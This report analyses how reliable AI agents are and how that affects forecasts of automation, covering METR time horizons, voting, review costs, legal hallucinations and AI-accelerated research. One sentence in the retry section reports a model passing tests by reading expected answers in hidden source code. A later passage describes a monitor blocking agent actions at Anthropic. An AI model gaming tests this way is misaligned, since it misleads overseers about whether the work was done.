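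METR has also warned that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A performance level far below METR's is therefore compatible with its measurements. Slower growth at the 80% success threshold is a more serious challenge, because it would mean METR's chart overstates the pace of progress on the work companies want done.

OpenAI's data can't yet show which of these is happening. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the study, passes on the company's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If researchers gave agents harder work in October than in March, the success rates understate progress. The rates could also overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents tend to fail and kept those for themselves.

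Success varied more between kinds of work than between task lengths. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but on only 35% of launches of training runs, 29% of tasks building training and test environments, and 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. A single 80% horizon averages over these differences, so it depends on the mix of work. An agent might be ready to monitor a training run unsupervised but far from ready to write the serving code, even if both jobs take a person an hour.

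### Data that could settle it

A large set of short tasks would distinguish the three curves. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the expected number of failures on 1,000 independent ten-minute tasks is about 7 with a constant hazard rate, 19 with the log-logistic curve in the table and 44 with the Weibull curve. Testers would have to check every failure by hand, because ten faulty tasks would be enough to make a constant hazard rate look like the log-logistic curve. They could then use one-minute tasks to test whether the agent has an error floor, meaning a failure rate that stops falling as tasks get shorter.

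To find out whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths, for example by starting agents from points where part of the work is already finished. Zhao argues that only such experiments can distinguish a rising hazard rate from a loose link between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty. Running each task many times in separate batches would also help, because a shared fault, such as a server failure, can make several runs in the same batch fail.

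Settling the dispute over OpenAI's figures requires a fixed sample of tasks. The company could save a few hundred tasks that its researchers delegated in March, with their files and instructions, and give them to each new model, so that changes in what people delegate wouldn't affect the results. The sample should include many tasks shorter than 30 minutes, to avoid extrapolating the 80% horizon from tasks of several hours. If the 80% horizon kept falling further behind the 50% horizon on that sample, forecasts based on the 50% trend would predict dates that are too early, with larger errors for longer jobs.

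## Whether checking and voting can make up for unreliable models

METR's time horizons describe agents working alone. In practice, a company can run an agent several times, test its output or pay someone to read it. Computer engineers already build reliable systems from unreliable parts in this way. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so some machines store extra bits that let them detect and correct these errors. If the same approach worked for language models, companies wouldn't have to wait for more reliable ones, and the third premise of the argument for longer timelines, that checking can't make up for a high error rate, would be false.

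### Retrying until a test passes

The simplest method is to run the agent again until its work passes a test. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven. But the user also has to know which attempt to keep. In the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* study, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 engineering tasks in at least one of five runs, but only nine in all five. A user could have had all 47 with a test that recognised a full solution, but would otherwise have had to guess which attempt to keep on 38 of them.

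Real tests make mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts, and the test wrongly passes a share *f* of the failures. Then

share of accepted work that is right = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

If *f*, the share of wrong attempts that pass the check, is 1% and the agent succeeds on half its attempts, 99% of the accepted work is right. If the agent succeeds on only one attempt in 100, that falls to about 50%. Retrying therefore works best on tasks the agent can already do fairly often. Cheating raises *f* because it can let an agent pass a test without doing the work. For example, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol finding the expected answer in hidden source code.

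A formal proof comes closest to having a perfect test. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks every inference, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts is still useful if the attempts take little compute.

### A million steps without a mistake

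Voting is an alternative for work that has no test. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to get a small language model through the 1,048,575 steps of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. They chose this task to find out how many steps in a row a language model could carry out without the help of a program.

They divided the task into single moves and called the model separately for each one. Each call supplied the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the previous move and the current position. The model returned one move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next call, so it never had to work from a long record of earlier moves.

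For each move, the researchers collected answers until one led every other by *k* votes. If each vote has a chance *p* of being right, and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), then

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by three, and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer now wins, with three more wrong votes and three fewer right ones. If *p* is 99%, this makes the sequence 99³, or about 970,000, times less likely. The same is true of every such sequence, so the wrong answer wins about once for every 970,000 times that the right one does.

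Over 1,048,575 steps, requiring a lead of three votes produces about one wrong decision on average, and the chance of making none is about 34%. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing the whole task.

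| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Voting takes this little computation only because the pieces are small. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 1,000-step piece without error about once in 23,000 attempts, so the correct answer would almost never appear often enough to win a vote.

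Before counting answers, Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, without trying to repair them. Around 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake and then kept repeating the same moves until it reached the token limit.

The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model. Its error rate per step was low enough for a lead of three votes to give a 95% chance of success, and the run finished without a mistake. One successful run is weak evidence for the 95% figure, since a system with a 34% chance would also finish about one run in three. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round of voting, as the theory predicted, which is better evidence.

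The theory also assumes that errors are independent. In an early test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, more steps began with two wrong votes than chance would explain, and discarding suspect answers removed only some of these cases. One step took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers the researchers published for that step, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end.

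Voting can't fix a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong votes all agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%. One such step in a million would make most runs fail.

Many jobs also don't divide into known steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a strategy from the insight needed to find one. Their main experiment tested only execution, because they supplied the strategy. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model divide up multiplication problems itself. With enough voting, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But people worked out how to divide multiplication into steps long ago. Nobody has a list of correct steps for planning a product launch, and two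 good plans may start differently, in which case votes on the first step wouldn't match.

### Mistakes that repeat from run to run

As a model produces more answers to a question, a vote settles on the answer it gives most often. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this limits voting's accuracy to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, however many attempts it makes. They measured this limit using other researchers' records of small Llama models. On grade-school mathematics, a model with eight billion weights was right on 77% of single attempts. Over 10,000 attempts per problem, it found the right answer to every problem at least once, but voting got only 87% of the problems right.

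The gap was wider for a model with one billion weights on 500 competition problems. Single attempts were right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% after about 64 attempts and hardly improved it after that. At least one of 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, so picking answers with a perfect test would have reached 88%. Newer models would score higher, but voting has the same limit for any model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

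Voting can even make a correct answer less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it did so for two small models on most of a set of hard science questions. The models were right on 34% and 27% of single attempts, and guessing would have scored 25%, so this is evidence about weak models on questions much too hard for them.

Agents gain little from voting because an early wrong action can send several runs in the same wrong direction. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, taking the majority answer from three runs added at most two percentage points to accuracy. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Repeated runs therefore seem more useful for deciding which jobs to give to a person than for correcting the answers. Rabanser and colleagues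 found that agents' ratings of their own confidence were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and checking whether runs agree could partly make up for that.

### Mistakes that different models share

A panel of different models should do better than a single model if each one fails on different questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

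Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. If *k* models vote and the average correlation between two models' errors is *φ*, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, and when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

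Both studies probably overstate the problem for other kinds of work. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so models that answer wrongly will sometimes choose the same one by chance. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people, and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

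*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. As models improve, they could therefore make fewer errors, but a second model could miss a larger share of them.

A model is less useful for checking another's work when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of jobs wrong, and a second model catches 90% of those errors. Only 1% of jobs are then still wrong, so accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. But if half of the errors come from misunderstandings that both models share, and the checker misses all of these while catching 90% of the rest, it catches only 45% of the errors, and 5.5% of jobs are still wrong.

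A checker can also examine the reasoning instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method designed to recover the right answer when most agents agree on a wrong one, if at least one has reasoned correctly. The method can't help when every agent is wrong, as all nine models were on 5.1% of Kohli's pairs.

### What human checking costs

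People can catch mistakes that models share, but their time is expensive. A February 2026 post on an online forum estimated the cost using Hamilton's curve with a shape parameter of 0.7. It assumed that an agent costs $17.60 in computing for each hour a person would need for the task, and that a reviewer earning $150 an hour spends 20% of the task's length checking each attempt. It also assumed that the company repeats the task until an attempt succeeds.

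With a 50% horizon of five hours, the agent succeeds on a 40-hour task 5% of the time, so it needs 19.5 attempts on average. The total cost is about $37,000, while a person would do the job for $6,000. Agents have improved since then. With a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, the agent succeeds about 27% of the time and needs 3.7 attempts on average. The total cost is then about $7,100, nearly two-thirds of it for review.

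The forum post gave no evidence for the 20% review share, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies the same assumptions to a 40-hour task with other review shares.

| Review time per attempt, as a share of the task's length | 5-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon | 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19,600 | $3,700 | $2,300 |
| 20% | $37,200 | $7,100 | $4,300 |
| 50% | $72,300 | $13,800 | $8,300 |

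An agent with a 16-hour horizon is much cheaper than a person at a 5% share, but at 50% it is more expensive even after its horizon doubles. The share will also differ between attempts, since a reviewer may need only a minute to reject a program that doesn't run, but days to find a subtle flaw in one that does.

The post's other weak assumption is that retries are independent, so that an agent that has failed a task three times is as likely to succeed on the fourth attempt as on the first. METR's records don't support this, because one model's runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent always succeeds on 27% of 40-hour tasks and always fails on the rest, retrying wastes money.

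A sensible company would stop after one or two failures and give the job to a person. If it stopped after one, with a 16-hour horizon and a 20% review share, it would pay $1,900 for the attempt and another $6,000 in the 73% of cases where the attempt failed. The average is about $6,300, slightly more than the cost of not using the agent. With a 5% review share, the average falls to about $5,400. Both estimates assume that failed work is worthless, although a person can often finish a job that an agent has mostly done.

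The choice of horizon matters even more. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, which gives about 190 attempts for a 40-hour task under the forum post's method. For such tasks, no plausible review share would make the agent worthwhile.

Dividing the task can cut the cost sharply, but only if someone checks each piece. On the post's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a four-hour piece 77% of the time. If ten agents each do one piece and nobody checks until the end, the whole job succeeds only 7% of the time, compared with 27% for one agent working straight through. The success rate is lower because the curve puts the highest risk at the start of a task, and each new agent goes through that stage again. (Zhao's analysis casts doubt on whether the risk falls during a task.) If a reviewer checks each piece and sends back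 the failures, each piece takes 1.3 attempts on average, and the whole job costs about $2,500. Dividing the work and joining the pieces would add to that cost, and the saving depends on finding pieces that someone can judge separately.

### Work that is cheap to check and work that isn't

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system built by the start-up Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean checked the argument line by line, but people still had to check that the theorem was the right one. Erdős's wording was ambiguous, so mathematicians had to agree on what he had meant before the proof could count as an answer. Reading a statement takes far less time than reading a proof, so human review was a small part of the work.

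No program can decide whether an evaluation measures something worth knowing, so when models designed evaluations for METR, its staff had to read the designs before judging them useless. Voting wouldn't have helped, because a panel of models would probably have shared the weaknesses that led to the bad designs and approved them. A reviewer needs nearly as much expertise as the author to spot a flawed design, and may need much of the time it would take to write a good one.

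When work is easy to check, developers can use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, and a user can then run the trained agent until its work passes. Success in mathematics or programming is therefore a poor guide to how soon agents will handle work that only an expert can judge.

Most office work has some parts that software can check and others that need a person's judgment. A program can recompute every figure in a financial report, but someone has to decide whether the recommendation follows from them. Suppose software can check 80% of a 40-hour job, and a person reviews the rest in half the time it would take to do it. The review share is then 10%, and with a 16-hour horizon the forum post's method gives a cost of about $4,900, less than the $6,000 for a person to do the job. If software could check only half of the job, the review share would be 25% and the cost would rise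 to about $8,200.

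## How much reliability useful work requires

When checking an agent's work costs too much, a company has to rely on the agent's own success rate. One way to decide how high that rate must be is to find out how often people fail at the same work.

### People as the standard

METR's time horizons are task lengths at fixed success rates, and METR also recorded how often its paid testers failed. A curve fitted to those records gives the testers a success rate of 80% on tasks that took about eight minutes, 50% on tasks that took 98 minutes, and about 22% on tasks that took 16 hours. If the curve held far beyond the data, a tester would have about a 7% chance of completing a task that takes a working month.

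GPT-5 had longer horizons than the testers at both 50% and 80%. The testers still did better on the longest tasks, because their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. With *t* in minutes, the two curves are roughly

odds that a tester succeeds = (98/*t*)^0.56

odds that GPT-5 succeeds = (137/*t*)^0.84

| Task length | Testers' success rate | GPT-5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 87% |
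| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

An online analysis from early 2026 proposes defining a model's horizon as the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the model, instead of the length at which the model has a fixed success rate. For GPT-5 that length is about four and a half hours, where both the model and people succeed about 36% of the time. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period.

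The result depends heavily on how good the testers were. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate falls with task length almost as slowly as theirs, so the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, which according to the analysis should not be taken literally. If better-motivated people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point would drop to 36 minutes. That change would move the projected date at which models overtake people on tasks of every length by only about half a year, because horizons on this measure grow so fast.

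METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to succeed. They also worked alone, whereas an employee can ask a colleague or hand the work in late. The 22% figure is therefore probably too low for people at work, though they would still rarely reach 99% on long projects.

### What a failure costs

The standard also depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that handing a job to an agent saves an amount *S*, and that each failure nobody catches costs an amount *L*. If the agent fails more often than a person would, the extra failures must cost less than the saving. Handing over the job therefore pays when

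agent's failure rate < person's failure rate + *S*/*L*

The table shows the highest failure rate that a company could accept if each job saves $50.

| Cost of a failure | If people fail 1% of the time | If people fail 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6% | 5% |
| $50,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 1% | 0.002% |

An agent needs many nines of reliability only when failures are very expensive and people rarely fail. The Princeton group's range of 99.9% to 99.999% fits such jobs but would be too strict for most office work. The formula assumes that an agent's failures cost no more than a person's, but they could cost more if thousands of copies of an agent made the same mistake before anyone noticed.

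All of this concerns automation, where nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. In assistance, a person reviews the output first, so a company can use a less reliable agent and have the reviewer spend time correcting its errors.

### Coding tools

Software developers adopted AI tools while the tools still made many mistakes. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers said they used AI tools or planned to. More developers distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

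When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from real software projects, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers could still use such code as a draft, because they could read and run it before anyone depended on it.

It is harder to establish whether the drafts save time. In METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. In a later trial with newer tools (METR, 2026), tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger among developers and tasks that the later trial did not include.

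*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports on Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own engineers, which included a survey of 132 of them. The engineers could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. So coding tools spread as assistants, even though they were too unreliable to automate most work.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest record of engineers improving the reliability of a machine that works in public. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the distance, while they handled the brakes and accelerator. Google started its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020,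 25 years after the minivan trip, and by April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

Human drivers set a very high standard of reliability. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every traffic death, so the chance of a death on a ten-mile trip is about one in eight million. That is nearly seven nines of reliability.

Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers. A 2025 study by the company's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road (confidence interval 39% to 99%). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer for bodily injury than with human drivers. Each added nine of reliability means a tenfold reduction in failures, and an 85% reduction is slightly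 less than that, so Waymo needed nearly all of its nines to match human drivers.

Analysts outside the company broadly agree about injuries. The journalist Timothy B. Lee read the reports that Waymo must file with the federal government and found that other drivers caused most of the serious crashes. Deaths are harder to judge because showing a low death rate takes so many miles. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more likely than human drivers to have a fatal crash. Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025.

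The remaining failures often affect many cars at once. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road, partly because they were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the company suspended its service. The cars were abstaining, in this report's terms, and abstention failed when thousands of requests for help arrived together.

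A single failure can also have consequences far beyond the injury itself. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the next year.

How far this history applies to office work depends largely on how long the work takes to check. Someone who supervises a car has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking takes as long as driving. Driver assistance has therefore spread to millions of cars without freeing many drivers to do anything else, and driving automation saved labour only when Waymo could remove the driver. A programmer can often check an hour's work in a few minutes, so an unreliable tool can already save time. Office mistakes, such as a wrong invoice, are also usually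 correctable, unlike a crash.

In other ways office work is harder. Driving is one job, with a limited set of actions and a simple fallback, which is to pull over. Office work covers many more kinds of task, as Karpathy says of software, and an agent negotiating with a supplier has no similar fallback except to hand the job back. The record from driving is thus a reasonable guide for work that people can't check in time, such as answering emergency calls, but it is probably too pessimistic for work that can wait for a reviewer.

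### Fabricated citations in court

Legal work shows how assistance can turn into automation without anyone deciding that it should. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Newspapers around the world covered the case, but others kept making the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 that November, and it passed 1,000 in 2026. The cases involve both lawyers and people who represented themselves. The database misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

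Lawyers kept adopting AI tools during the same period. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share who used AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Specialist products reduced hallucination but didn't eliminate it. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search real legal documents, and found that they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

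These lawyers skipped a quick check. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists, though confirming that it supports the argument takes longer. Skipping the check may still have seemed sensible to a busy lawyer. If an AI draft saves $500 of work and a fabricated case brings a $5,000 fine, the formula gives a tolerable failure rate of about 10%, and the rate is higher if some fabrications go uncaught. But much of the harm falls on clients, opponents and judges, who don't share in the saving.

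People can end up using a model unsupervised even when it is too unreliable for that. As models improve, the temptation to skip checks may grow, because a reviewer who has found no mistakes in the last 50 documents has less reason to read the next one closely. A forecaster who assumes that firms will keep checking until models are reliable enough could predict that automation will come later than it does, and underestimate the damage it causes.

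### AI research at Anthropic

AI research is the work that matters most for timelines, since faster research brings every later system forward. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying whether its models were accelerating its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

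The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. The Argentine news site Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

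The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

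METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

How many nines of reliability useful work requires depends on how the AI helps. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI sped up their work mainly as an assistant, not by working on its own. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw signs that this could change soon. Anthropic's own index is consistent with that finding. By August 2026, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the research work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads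 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that AI "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction under human oversight.

Anthropic staff reported much larger gains than METR did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. The two figures can be compatible, since someone who works 12 times as fast on half of a job, and at the old speed on the rest, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

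Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

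METR acknowledges disagreement within its team, and its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine the evidence. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. In METR's favour, it took no payment from Anthropic, and part of its conclusion was unwelcome to the company. Anthropic had said in August that its models hadn't reached a threshold it had set itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

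### Whether research needs more nines

If METR is right, AI research at one company has roughly doubled in speed with agents that still fail often and need supervision. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Research can tolerate failures because many of them do little harm and are easy to detect. If an agent proposes ten changes to a training method and nine make the model worse, researchers can use the test scores to find the one to keep.

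Supervision does limit how far the acceleration can go. If people must still do a share *r* of the work at their old speed, then

greatest possible speed-up = 1/*r*

If people still do half of the work, research can at most double in speed. If they do a quarter, it can go at most four times as fast, and if they do a tenth, ten times. This calculation ignores computing power, and research would be slower still if experiments had to wait for it. To go from a twofold to a tenfold speed-up, people would have to stop doing or reviewing most of what they now handle. An agent's failure rate would then matter much more, because subtle errors could pass from one experiment into the next.

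Additional nines of reliability may therefore be needed only after the first doubling. According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months but wasn't confident in that assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outside readers can't tell how much weight METR gave to reliability.

Naam's objection that benchmarks overstate what agents do in real work is stronger against forecasts of autonomous work than against METR's finding, since METR attributes most of the gain to assistance. He also uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Agents at both companies may work poorly alone but be very useful to the people who supervise them.

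Research requires much higher reliability against some failures than against bad experiments. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. An online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 (0.002%), or more than 20,000 that month. Many of these may have been harmless, but if one in 1,000 would have damaged something outside the company, the monitor would have to catch about 20 such actions a month without missing any.

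## How far slow reliability gains would push back timelines

A forecast based on 50% horizons estimates when agents will complete half of the tasks of a given length. A company that needs 99% success has to wait longer. The extra wait depends on the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons and on how fast horizons grow.

### Turning a success rate into a date

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the success curve keeps its shape, so that the 99% horizon doubles every four months too. With a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Growing 69-fold takes 6.1 doublings, because 2^6.1 is about 69. The 99% horizon therefore reaches any given length 6.1 × 4, or about 24, months after the 50% horizon does. In general,

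delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon)

On the Weibull curve, the number of doublings is 6.1/*k*. If *k* is 0.6, that is 10.2 doublings, or about 41 months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, according to the report by The Information that Faisal relays, and using it shortens these delays only slightly.

| Curve | Doublings between the horizons | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
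|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 6.1 | 22 months | 24 months | 43 months |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.86 | 7.7 | 28 months | 31 months | 54 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 10.2 | 37 months | 41 months | 71 months |

Estimating calendar dates also requires a starting point. The same report puts the 50% horizon of the best models at about a working week. Naam cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every four months, the dates are as follows.

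| Standard | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on month-long tasks | July 2027 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 80% success on month-long tasks | February 2028 | May 2028 | June 2028 |
| 99% success on one-hour tasks | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 99% success on month-long tasks | August 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |

The last row sets a standard that people probably don't meet, since METR's testers would rarely finish a month-long task. The row above it may be more relevant to much office work. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so an agent that handles short, unrelated jobs doesn't need a long 99% horizon. All of these dates are for work like METR's test tasks, where success is easy to check. Agents could take much longer to become reliable at work that depends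 on judgment.

### When a delay becomes a ceiling

On a logarithmic chart, the 50% and 99% horizons in this calculation are parallel lines, so the 99% horizon reaches every length that the 50% horizon does, but later. If the 99% line went flat, that would indicate a ceiling.

The gap could also widen while the 99% horizon keeps growing. A 50% horizon that doubles every four months grows by three doublings a year. If the gap between the two horizons starts at 6.1 doublings and widens by one doubling a year, the 99% horizon grows by only two doublings a year. It then reaches today's 50% horizon after 37 months, instead of the 24 months it would take with a constant gap. For tasks 16 times as long, the 99% horizon arrives 45 months after the 50% horizon. If the gap instead narrows by one doubling a year, these delays are 18 and 14 months. The 99% horizon stops growing only if the gap widens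 by three doublings a year, as fast as the 50% horizon grows.

An error floor can make one reliability standard unattainable while barely delaying a lower one. In METR's variant with a floor of one failure in 200, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about five months later than without the floor, but 99.9% success is impossible for tasks of any length.

The evidence on the curve's shape mostly suggests a steady gap. In his February 2026 post, Ord notes that *k* stayed close to 0.6 as models improved. The gains came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard rate by the same proportion at every stage of a task.

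Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to be an exception. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reported that its 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models'. Ord had expected it to have a lower *k*, closer to the 0.37 estimated for people, which would have explained the gap between its two horizons. But Hamilton estimated that its *k* was much the same as other agents'. Ord calls this puzzling and suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

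### If growth slows or speeds up

A slowdown in horizon growth would delay meeting a strict reliability standard more than a lenient one. In the example above, the 50% horizon reaches a working month in July 2027. If horizons then started doubling every seven months instead of four, that date wouldn't change, but on METR's curve the date for 99% success on month-long tasks would move from early 2030 to early 2032. A forecaster who requires very high reliability is therefore relying on fast growth to continue for longer.

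Progress may slow because companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and that shift can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their budgets. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress would slow when spending did. METR found that the measured doubling time is also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

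METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If horizons at every success rate grew twice as fast, the 31-month delay would shrink to about 15 months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A delay of a few doublings would then hardly matter.

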